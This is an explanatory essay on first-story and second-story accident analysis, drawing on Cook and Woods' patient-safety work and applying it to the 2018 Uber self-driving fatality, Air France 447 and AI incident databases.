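# First and second stories in accident analysis, applied to AI incidents

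## What are first and second stories, and why do investigators tell the first one?

In accident research, a "first story" and a "second story" are two ways of explaining a failure. A first story gives a simple cause, usually a mistake by the person closest to the outcome, such as a surgeon amputating the wrong leg or a pilot moving the wrong lever. A second story explains how tools, pressures, organisation and ordinary working habits combined to produce the accident, and how the same work usually goes right. The distinction grew out of research on medicine, aviation and nuclear power. It also matters for AI incidents, events in which an AI system contributes to harm, because investigators must decide whether to look beyond the driver, user or model closest to the harm.

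The terms come from a workshop that the National Patient Safety Foundation held in Chicago in December 1997, the year the American Medical Association launched the foundation. It brought together about 20 researchers on human performance and organisations and a similar number of health care leaders. The first day covered the contrast between the two stories, and the second covered incident reporting. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist at the University of Chicago, and David Woods, a professor of ergonomics at Ohio State University, wrote the record of the meeting, *A Tale of Two Stories* (1998), with Charlotte Miller, who organised it.

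### Celebrated accidents and researched ones

The workshop began with what Cook and Woods call "celebrated" accidents, seven medical disasters that newspapers had made famous. In the best known, a surgeon amputated the wrong leg of Willie King, a patient in Florida. The public focused on the surgeon, and regulators took away the surgeon's licence to "send a message". Cook and Woods find the same pattern across these cases. People blame whoever was nearest in time and space and could have acted differently, the hospital writes a new rule or calls for more vigilance, and "finding the culprit ends the investigation".

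Cook and Woods begin their own reading of the case by noting that limbs and many organs come in pairs, so surgery always carries a risk of operating on the wrong side. Hospitals know this and have several defences against it. In the Florida case all of them failed at once, and Cook and Woods take that as evidence about how hospitals keep such defences working under pressure. A footnote adds that reports emerged after the workshop that the same surgeon had been involved in a "wrong patient" case. Cook and Woods see glimmers of a deeper story there too, but one would also expect a repeat if the individual surgeon mattered.

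They could not settle it, because the public accounts of the celebrated cases had too little detail to support a second story. For second stories, they turned to three "uncelebrated" problems that researchers had studied closely: injuries during keyhole gallbladder surgery, errors in identifying blood antibodies, and drug-infusion devices that behaved unexpectedly in the operating room. The comparison is therefore uneven, because it sets newspaper coverage of some accidents against months of research on others. Nobody at the workshop told both stories about the same celebrated case. The infusion-device case comes closest to a fair test, because a first story was told and a second later replaced it.

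### The infusion device

Cook and colleagues were already studying anaesthetists at work when one of them heard informally about an odd event during a heart operation. In cardiac anaesthesia, the team sets up several computerised infusion devices in advance, each to deliver a fast-acting drug at a controlled rate. This time the team had assembled one incorrectly, so that fluid could run through it unchecked, which engineers call free flow. Nobody noticed, because closed stopcocks further down the line were holding the drug back.

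| What the team saw and did | What the drug was doing |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure rises. An anaesthetist starts the device holding a drug to lower it. An alarm sounds and the screen reports no flow. | Nothing: the stopcocks block the line. |
| A colleague finds the stopcocks closed and opens them all. The pressure has meanwhile come down, so nobody restarts the device. | It begins to run freely into the patient. |
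| The pressure drops too far. The team injects other drugs to raise it and scans the devices; the display shows this one as not running. | It keeps running. |
| They press the OFF button anyway. | It keeps running: the button cuts the power and leaves the line open. |
| While preparing another infusion, they notice that a full bag is now empty. | The whole bag has gone in. |

The device's sensor hid the drip chamber, where someone might have seen the drops falling. Foil covered the bag because light affects the drug. The team controlled the pressure well enough that the patient suffered no lasting harm, so this was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

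The manufacturer and the senior practitioners blamed operator error. One comment was that you can't make devices idiotproof. Other anaesthetists thought their own skill and vigilance would have protected them.

One week later it happened to a senior practitioner. This time the screen was completely blank and the device looked switched off, but drug was still flowing, which everyone had thought impossible. The researchers took the device away in that condition. They varied the setup of another unit until it did the same, with a video recorder running and the manufacturer's representative in the room.

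The investigation that followed took nearly nine months and had no funding. The team watched anaesthetists set up and use the devices, tested the devices in an engineering laboratory, and investigated two more incidents. They found ambiguous alarms, several hidden modes of operation, and feedback so weak that a device could look idle while delivering a drug. Practitioners sometimes misassembled devices in ordinary use too, without ill effect, because the other conditions for an accident were missing. As a private precaution, one anaesthetist started the day by running every device at a high rate into a garbage pail to see whether any alarm went off.

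The findings also led to a prediction, which most verdicts of operator error do not. The device should behave erratically while staff wheeled a patient to intensive care, because it counted falling drops and sideways movement could throw them out of the detector's path. Later, a hospital conference discussed a patient who had become unstable on that journey with one of these devices attached. The researchers could not reconstruct what the device had done, so the case is at most suggestive. They had also suspected a problem between user and computer from the start, which may have biased them towards finding one, but they had reproduced the "impossible" state on a second unit. Their redesign showed the device's actual flow beside the intended flow and added a visible control that physically stopped the flow.

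### Sharp end and blunt end

Cook and Woods conclude from the researched cases that the factors behind an accident are "each necessary but only jointly sufficient", meaning that removing any one would have prevented the accident, but none would have caused it alone. In the operating room case, those factors included the faulty assembly, the opened stopcocks, the hidden drip chamber and the misleading display. Taken strictly, this is a strong claim, because nobody tested whether a transparent bag, for example, would have prevented the accident. But even if the strict claim is wrong, there were several places to intervene, and retraining the anaesthetist was only one of them.

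Second stories also include the ways people prevent accidents, which the usual picture of human error leaves out. Complex systems have far more openings for failure than actual accidents, and Cook and Woods credit most of the difference to practitioners, who spot trouble early, work around bad equipment and recover from slips. The garbage pail is an example. An investigator who studies only the day it went wrong will miss the work that prevented accidents on other days.

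Practitioners do this at what safety researchers call the sharp end, where people such as nurses, pilots and anaesthetists handle the hazardous process directly. The blunt end consists of the managers, regulators, economic policy makers and technology suppliers who control the resources and constraints, and who may demand more output and fewer failures at the same time. It includes the device's manufacturer and a hospital that buys the device and decides how much time staff get to set it up.

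### Why the blame stops at the sharp end

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) reports that investigations of large systems typically attribute about 75% of critical incidents to human error. It gives four reasons why this verdict is so common. Some operator is always close to the failure and often has formal responsibility for safety. Tracing the causes further back requires reconstructing what that person saw and thought, which is hard and which few investigations manage. Operators are also so good at preventing accidents that outsiders credit the design with the safety and notice the operator only when something goes wrong. Finally, investigators already know the outcome.

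Knowing the outcome has two separate effects. Hindsight bias makes the outcome look more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias makes the same decision look worse because it turned out badly. Cook and Woods call both "hindsight bias", though the typical experiment they describe under that name, in which two groups grade identical conduct with different outcomes, tests outcome bias. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook explain that they use the term broadly, for anyone looking back to judge someone else's performance. The difference still matters to an investigator, since a reviewer who knows exactly how small the risk was, and so is free of hindsight bias, can still mark a surgeon down because the patient died.

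Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as having been more likely once you believe it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups were each also told that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of the four read a false ending. In one run, students who were told no outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those told that the British had won gave them 57.2%. Students who were told no outcome gave the Gurkhas a 21.3% chance, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave them 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over four events, and in all of them the group told an outcome rated it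 as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, but they still rated the probability of the reported outcome 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

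The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, an accident investigator reading a log may give more weight to the entry that pointed towards the crash than to the many that pointed elsewhere.

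**Outcome bias.** In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told participants the odds, so that they did not have to judge what the decision-maker could have foreseen. In one of the 15 medical cases, a man of 55 has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty undergraduates rated such decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision scored an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap between good and bad outcomes was 0.70 points. The students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but they still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

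Twenty undergraduates are a small sample, and they may judge differently from accident reviewers. The closest of the three experiments to a real accident review is Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), *Effect of outcome on physician judgements of appropriateness of care*, in which anaesthetists judged the care given by other anaesthetists. According to Woods and Cook, they read cases with identical care but different outcomes, and consistently rated the care substandard when the outcome was bad and up to standard when it was neutral.

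Later replications support outcome bias more clearly than hindsight bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one ending, so they had no earlier answer to stay consistent with. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original 1988 study. It appeared even among people who said outcomes should be ignored.

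Fischhoff's result has held up less well. FORRT's entry on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) reran the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, reran it with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between the groups, though pooling every comparison gave a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations. The other failed replication, from 2024, also tested for a link with depressive symptoms, and its result is worded almost identically, so the two may rest on one set of data. Beyond Fischhoff's vignettes, Woods and colleagues cite demonstrations of the bias with general knowledge and with doctors rating diagnoses. The bias probably exists, but its size in any particular review is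 unknown.

It is sometimes reasonable to infer a bad decision from a bad outcome. Baron and Hershey argue that a judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can fairly treat the outcome as evidence about the decision. They accept, for example, that bad decisions are a reasonable first hypothesis for a space-shuttle accident. Relying on the outcome becomes a mistake once better evidence about the decision is available. Most accident inquiries start without that evidence and should stop relying on the outcome as they collect it.

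Judging decisions by their outcomes can also make the next accident more likely. Keyhole gallbladder surgery carries a risk of cutting the bile duct. A surgeon who cannot see the anatomy clearly can switch to an open operation, but the patient then has more pain and a longer hospital stay. When the switch goes well, it looks needless afterwards. Cook and Woods note that the reactions of colleagues, administrators and referring doctors influence what surgeons do next time, and that managing the risk properly means sometimes switching when it will turn out to have been unnecessary.

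Warning reviewers about hindsight bias does not seem to prevent it. According to Woods and colleagues, the method with the best record is to make reviewers explain how each of the other possible outcomes could have happened.

### Local rationality

That exercise reduces the influence of knowing the outcome, but it does not explain what the people involved were doing. Woods and colleagues explain that with what they call local rationality, the principle that people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, attention and goals at the time. The principle comes from Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, who argued in 1957 that the mind's capacity is very small compared with the problems it faces, so human rationality is always "bounded". Woods and colleagues' book is about people, but they apply the same limit to machine problem-solvers.

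An investigator can look for problems in knowledge, attention and goals. Knowledge may be wrong, missing or inert. Inert knowledge is knowledge that a person has, and would recognise as important afterwards, but does not recall under pressure. Attention can shift too easily or stay fixed, as when a team keeps to an early diagnosis while the evidence changes. Goals conflict, as they did for an anaesthetist in one of the book's cases. She was in charge of a busy weekend schedule and assigned every available colleague to waiting patients, although a rule required someone to stay free for emergencies. No emergency came and the urgent cases finished quickly. Reviewers would have called her decision an error if a trauma patient had arrived, but they could also have called it an error to hold someone back if a waiting patient had suffered from the delay.

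Woods and colleagues ask how the problem could have been *hard* to see, whereas asking "How could they have missed it?" assumes that it was there to see. Woods and Cook propose reconstructing the situation as the participants saw it. In the operating room, the anaesthetists believed that the infusion had never started, and the display indicated the same. A patient with falling blood pressure needed their attention more than a device that appeared to be doing nothing.

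An action can be locally rational and still be wrong. The anaesthetists assembled the device incorrectly, and Woods and colleagues say that some actions are clearly erroneous. Investigators can use the principle of local rationality to find out why a mistake seemed sensible, which matters because whatever made it seem sensible to one competent person will probably still be there for the next.

It also applies to the designers and managers at the blunt end, who work with partial knowledge, deadlines and budgets too. This keeps a second story from simply shifting the blame to them. The book opens with a parable in which some "enlightened people" clear an operator and accuse the organisation. The managers and designers answer that they could not have known the consequences and that their accusers have the benefit of hindsight. The enlightened people do not know what to say. The book does not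 have a full answer either, but holds that what counts as the cause depends partly on who is asking and why. A second story is better informed than a first story, but someone still has to choose where the explanation stops.

### A computer as critic

The uncelebrated case most relevant to AI was a study of blood testing in the 1990s. Before a transfusion, laboratory technicians identify the antibodies in a patient's blood by reading a pattern of reactions from a table. Smith and colleagues wanted to build a computer tutor for this task, so they first asked what made it hard. One difficulty was the paper form, whose identical rows made it easy to slip from one line to the next. Cook and Woods remark that this flaw is obvious in hindsight, but nobody had thought it significant before. Other cases were hard in themselves because reactions were weak or antibodies masked one another, and practising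 technicians got some of these wrong almost half the time. Few patients came to harm, largely because a later cross-match catches many of the mistakes.

Part of the team had wanted a machine to do the job alone. But the artificial intelligence software failed on the same cases that people did, so the team tried combining the two. In one arrangement, the computer solved the problem and the technician checked its answer. In the other, the technician solved it and the computer commented on the work, for instance when the technician ruled out an antibody without good grounds. The computer had the same knowledge in both, but the pair did significantly better when the technician solved the problem and the computer commented.

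Cook and Woods report that, across studies of this kind, the advantage is in some cases as much as 30%. Their explanation is that a ready-made answer narrows what the person goes on to consider, so people tend to agree with the computer even when its first assessment is poor. In laboratory tests of the antibody system itself, the critic improved performance by 30% to 60%. Students who spent two or three hours with the tutor after finishing their formal course improved by about 90% on test cases.

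These results came from 1990s software that was brittle outside a narrow range, so they cannot show how people should best divide the work with a far stronger machine. If a technician had approved a wrong answer from the computer, a first story would have blamed the technician for not checking it. In the experiment, much of the trouble came from making the technician the checker, a decision made by someone at the blunt end. By 1998 the tutoring software was available for the cost of the disks, and nobody had the job of maintaining it or getting laboratories to use it.

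## What does a second story add to the 2018 Uber self-driving fatality?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. Like the laboratory technician who checked the computer's answers, she had to watch an automated system and step in when it went wrong.

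In the first story, Vasquez was looking at her phone and so did not see Herzberg in time. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how quickly the coverage settled on this explanation. Websites and television stations looped a clip of Vasquez glancing into her lap and then gasping, and Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault".

Much of this story is true. The main evidence comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip, and she looked down towards where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the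 tablet recorded no input.

### The last six seconds

Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. In between, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did next.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
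| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
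| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its past movement. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the past movement, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. For about four seconds, Herzberg walked towards the car's lane while the software handled her as a series of new objects. It could not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk meant to cross the road. It could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

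Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but no alarm alerted the driver when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if braking within a set limit could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to soften the crash. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports that police calculated Herzberg needed time to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear. Slowing a little earlier might have given her that time.

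The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't able to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement across the road with its braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. Volvo's system also handled pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that for most of the last four seconds. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

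Uber's engineers had reasons for these choices. The systems were in fact incompatible, and a human operator was there to step in if the software failed. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber had recorded in self-driving mode since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the back of a test car, which may have made needless braking look like the more pressing danger. Still, by December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands took priority, and removed the delay.

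### The company and the state

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made logging simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber's managers had themselves grown complacent because the car was performing so well.

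The remaining driver worked with little supervision. A camera faced her, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management.

Arizona let Uber test without applying for permission or showing how it would manage the risks, as long as someone was in the car. The federal road safety regulator invited companies to submit their own safety assessments, but did not require or evaluate them. Macrae reports that Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked its licences. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing. When the NTSB finished its report 20 months later, other companies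 could still test there as Uber had.

### What made the phone seem safe

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and notice failures less often when they are rare. Investigators call this automation complacency. Vasquez had also learned from experience that looking away was harmless. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

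Local rationality would explain her conduct this way, but "73 uneventful trips" may exaggerate how well the car drove. Macrae cites a press report that Uber's cars needed human intervention every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash, and the route was 11.2 miles long. That night, the system had handed back control about 19 minutes before the impact. An alarm sounded, Vasquez took over within three seconds, and ten seconds later she switched the system back on. She may have learned to rely on the alarm more than on the car, which would have made the silent one-second delay especially dangerous for her.

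None of this excuses Vasquez's phone use. She started streaming before the car reached the public road, so she was not distracted just because the drive was dull. She knew that Uber banned phones, and her training covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, whom Uber's drivers met routinely. But Uber caught 18 other drivers breaking the phone rule from April 2017 to February 2018, even though it checked only occasionally. Replacing Vasquez would have left the next driver in the same job with the same temptation.

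### Three accounts of one crash

The NTSB's analysis covers all of this, yet its official "probable cause" is that Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

The human-factors specialist Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but calls its conclusion "astonishing". He argues that if inattention is the normal result of a job like Vasquez's, the cause lies with the company that designed the job. He suspects that the NTSB chose Vasquez because her conduct came last before the crash. But Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure came just as late, and the NTSB named neither as the probable cause. Green cites a review of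 27 of the agency's accident investigations, in which it named a human as the cause 26 times.

Green goes further and concludes that looking at the road would have made no difference. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react. As evidence that she was visible, it cites a test in which a police officer driving at 5 mph spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer knew to look for a pedestrian, so the test shows only that a driver could have seen Herzberg. Green is right that an unsuspecting driver might have reacted later. But even a partial slowdown might have saved her, so the evidence doesn't justify his certainty that attention would have been useless.

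Green is also less generous to Herzberg than to Vasquez. He calls Herzberg's behaviour "probably the major cause" and says that she could easily have waited. This is a first story about Herzberg, and it uses the "she could have done otherwise" reasoning that he rejects for Vasquez. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood and crossed near signs that told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. But the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and the central reservation where she stepped off had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. The NTSB learned almost nothing about her day, so nobody has reconstructed the crossing from her point of view.

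Macrae, who studies organisational risk at the University of Nottingham, coded 48 official, company and press reports on the crash. He sorted what he found into five domains of "sociotechnical" risk (risk that arises from people, organisations and technology together) and did not try to pick a main cause.

| Domain | Where the risk comes from | Example from the Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How parts of the system depend on one another | New software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests |
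| Organisational | How people supervise and manage the work | No alert told drivers that the braking delay had begun |
| Technological | What the technology can and cannot do | Changing an object's label discarded its past movement |
| Epistemic | What people know, and fail to learn | A test car drove on the pavement, and reportedly nobody reviewed the incident for days |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs and habits | Staff had no authority to halt testing over a safety concern |

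This account adds commercial pressure, which the NTSB hardly discusses. In 2016, Uber's chief executive called self-driving cars a matter of survival for the company. Macrae also cites a press report that Uber set a target of at most one "bad experience" per ride in November 2017 and removed emergency braking a few days later. If the report is right, Uber limited the braking at least partly for passengers' comfort. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, and both reasons may have played a part.

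Macrae's framework is more useful as a checklist than as an explanation. It contains 24 patterns of failure, and he does not say which mattered most. Other companies competing to develop self-driving cars may have shown many of the same patterns without killing anyone. Much of the cultural evidence comes from journalists, some of whom relied on unnamed insiders, and Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on a single case.

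### Where should the explanation stop?

A critic could object that a second story has no natural end. An investigator can trace Vasquez's distraction to Uber's oversight, then to Arizona's rules, then to competition between states for a new industry, and further back still. The consultancy Human Reliability describes the second story as "a direction of travel" with several layers, from working conditions on the day to management decisions made years earlier. That description helps investigators look deeper but gives them no rule for when to stop.

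The best way to decide how far back to trace an accident's causes is to ask what somebody can change. The NTSB in effect did this in its recommendations. It made six: two to the federal regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and one to Uber. None concerned Vasquez or how drivers should behave. The agency gave the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but it addressed its recommendations to the organisations that could change the conditions of testing.

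This rule has two weaknesses. An investigator who works for a company may find that only the drivers can change, so someone with wider powers or no stake in the outcome should also investigate. Some possible changes would also have made no difference. For example, the NTSB criticises Uber at length for neglecting its own drug tests, yet finds that drugs played no part in Vasquez's driving. The neglect is evidence of weak management, but fixing it would not have saved Herzberg. An investigator should therefore stop when going further would no longer identify a change that could plausibly prevent a similar death.

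### Who should answer for it?

Another objection is that if everyone contributed, nobody is responsible. The courts held only Vasquez responsible. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, Reuters). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The plea deal allowed the conviction to become a misdemeanour if she completed probation (ABC15). Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and in March 2019 prosecutors in Yavapai County found no basis for charging the company.

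Elish calls this outcome a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human with limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Before prosecutors charged Vasquez, Elish predicted that self-driving cars would "probably" create such zones.

The term fits Vasquez only in part. She could not change the software or bring back her colleague, but she could have put the phone away and used the brake. Elish also gives a counterexample to the pattern, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses. Blame went to the manufacturer, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry.

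Doctors have argued about blame for longer. In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost agreed that most medical errors call for better systems. But some doctors kept skipping simple precautions, such as cleaning their hands, even where hospitals had made them easy. Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties, including a short suspension from treating patients. The hospital would first have to teach the rule, remove obstacles to following it, and check fairly whether people did.

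By that standard, Vasquez was accountable for breaking a rule she knew, and Uber had not met its own obligations. It taught drivers the rule and threatened to dismiss anyone who broke it, but rarely checked whether they followed it. It also asked drivers to report their own violations, and the threat of dismissal gave a driver who was struggling to pay attention good reason to keep quiet.

A second story is compatible with punishing someone. It can also widen accountability, because it identifies the managers and officials who also had choices. It cannot determine how much blame each person deserves, and US law keeps that question partly separate. The NTSB does not assign fault, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The separation is less clear in practice because, as Green points out, most readers will take "probable cause" to mean "to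 blame".

### Air France 447

The same questions arise with far more mature automation than Uber's. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In Elish's account, ice blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's speed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped protecting against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

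The design made the mistake harder to correct. The aircraft's two control sticks did not move together, so neither pilot could feel that one was pulling while the other pushed. As the nose rose further, the computer rejected the extreme readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

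French investigators blamed a combination of equipment, training and crew responses, but Elish found that American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

In both accidents, people who had mostly been watching a machine suddenly had to take over, and the system gave them poor information about what it was doing. The French pilots had too many alarms, while Vasquez had only one, a fifth of a second before the impact. Inattention cannot be the common factor, because the pilots were trying desperately to save the aircraft. The NTSB has found overreliance on automation in other crashes too, including two in which drivers were using driver-assistance systems.

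Other parts of the case were specific to Uber. Air France was flying a certified aircraft with two pilots at the controls. Uber was testing unfinished software on a public road with a single driver, and had switched off a working safety system. The person its car killed had never agreed to take part in the test.

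## Can AI incident reports and databases carry second stories?

The Uber crash got a second story because it was a transport accident, and a federal agency with access to the car's data spent 20 months investigating it. Most AI incidents get no such investigation. What people can learn from them depends on who reports them and what happens to the reports.

The second day of the Chicago workshop covered the same problem in medicine. According to Cook and Woods, many people believed that the reporting systems, most of them mandatory, picked up less than 5% of the incidents they should have. Collecting more reports would not have been enough, because the reports about the infusion device recorded only operator error.

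### How pilots report near misses

The workshop's model was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, pays for most of it. Charles Billings, the physician who set it up in the 1970s, explained to the workshop that pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants voluntarily report incidents that injured nobody, while accidents go to the NTSB.

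Each report arrives with a strip that identifies the sender. An expert, often a retired pilot, reads it and may phone the sender for more detail. The staff then remove the strip and any other identifying details, index the report under 60 or 70 headings, and keep the rest of the narrative. People who report get limited immunity from FAA penalties. The staff share their findings with pilots in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*. In 1997 the system took in 35,000 to 40,000 reports a year for about $2 million, and it had never breached confidentiality.

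A single report can be enough to prompt action. About two years after the system began, a pilot wrote that an airliner leaving Los Angeles had tended to roll sharply to one side, and that the crew had struggled to correct it. Two panels on one wing had been sticking up since before the aircraft left its stand. The panels had no sensors, and the crew could not see them from the cockpit. An officer had inspected the aircraft from outside, but the hydraulic power was off, and without it the controls can rest in any position. Within 24 hours, Billings's staff were phoning the people who needed to know.

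Billings told the workshop that "counting incidents is a waste of time". Reporting is voluntary, so nobody knows what share of events the reports represent. Giving immunity to people who report distorts the numbers further. Once air traffic computers could detect aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, pilots had a reason to report every such lapse before the FAA took action against them. These reports are repetitive, but they explain how the aircraft strayed, which the computer doesn't record. Several airlines changed their procedures as a result.

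Billings thought a reporting system needed an industry that agreed it lacked information, and a respected, independent body to run it. That body needed enough money to hire readers as expert as the people writing the reports, and enough time to win over those who would have to act on the findings. He had learned the importance of agreement from what he called his worst mistake in 40 years. He had assumed the FAA wanted the system because its head had asked for it, but nobody had consulted the agency's roughly 22,000 staff, including those who enforced the rules.

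Support from the wider industry later saved the system. The system's staff had reported that near collisions were most likely in the busiest controlled airspace, which the FAA had been calling the safest place to fly. An attempt to remove the immunity followed, but Congress stopped it.

### Phenotype and genotype

Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in human performance, gave the workshop two terms borrowed from biology. The phenotype of an incident is what visibly happened, including what people did wrong. The genotype is the underlying pattern of factors that produced it. Incidents that look different can share a genotype. The infusion device delivered a drug while its display showed no flow, and Uber's car began a one-second braking delay without alerting its driver. In both cases, arguably, an automated system did not show what it was doing to the person meant to supervise it.

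An analyst can't observe a genotype directly and has to infer it from the details of the event and knowledge of the work. The analyst may get it wrong, but if the narrative survives, someone else can check the inference against it.

Sorting reports into categories often prevents them from carrying second stories. Hollnagel described an industrial reporting system that people used willingly but from which its owners learned almost nothing, because the staff classified each report and lost the informative parts of the story. Once two events are in the same category, they look identical. "Human error" is almost always one of the categories, and several participants said that analysis tends to stop there. The ASRS also has an elaborate set of categories, but its analysts use them to find related narratives, which they then read.

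### Building a database from press reports

Aviation's example inspired the AI Incident Database, whose numbered entries had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. It covers alleged harms and near misses. But its editors rely mainly on news stories and other public documents, so they can usually record a near miss only after someone has made it public.

Counts of AI incident reports are no better a guide to frequency than the ASRS's. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that a batch of 148 new entries contained so many from Kosovo because reports of manipulated election videos there had prompted its editor to search the local press for earlier cases.

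Press reports rarely explain why an AI system failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes a way for outsiders to infer the cause. An annotator first records what the system was for, such as translation, which press reports nearly always make clear. They then use earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, along with expert knowledge, to infer which technology was probably involved and how it probably failed. They mark each label "known" or "potential" and attach the supporting passage and their reasoning.

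In the first 41 incidents, 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% "potential". Those figures include labels for the systems' purposes, which are easier to identify than causes, so the share of known causes is probably lower. The labeling also risks circularity, because an early guess about one translation failure can shape the label on the next. A later reader can at least use the attached passages and reasoning to challenge the guess. But the scheme's causes are all technical, so an annotator using it on the Uber crash could record the software's trouble with classifying Herzberg, but would have no label for Uber's decision to put one person in the car instead of two.

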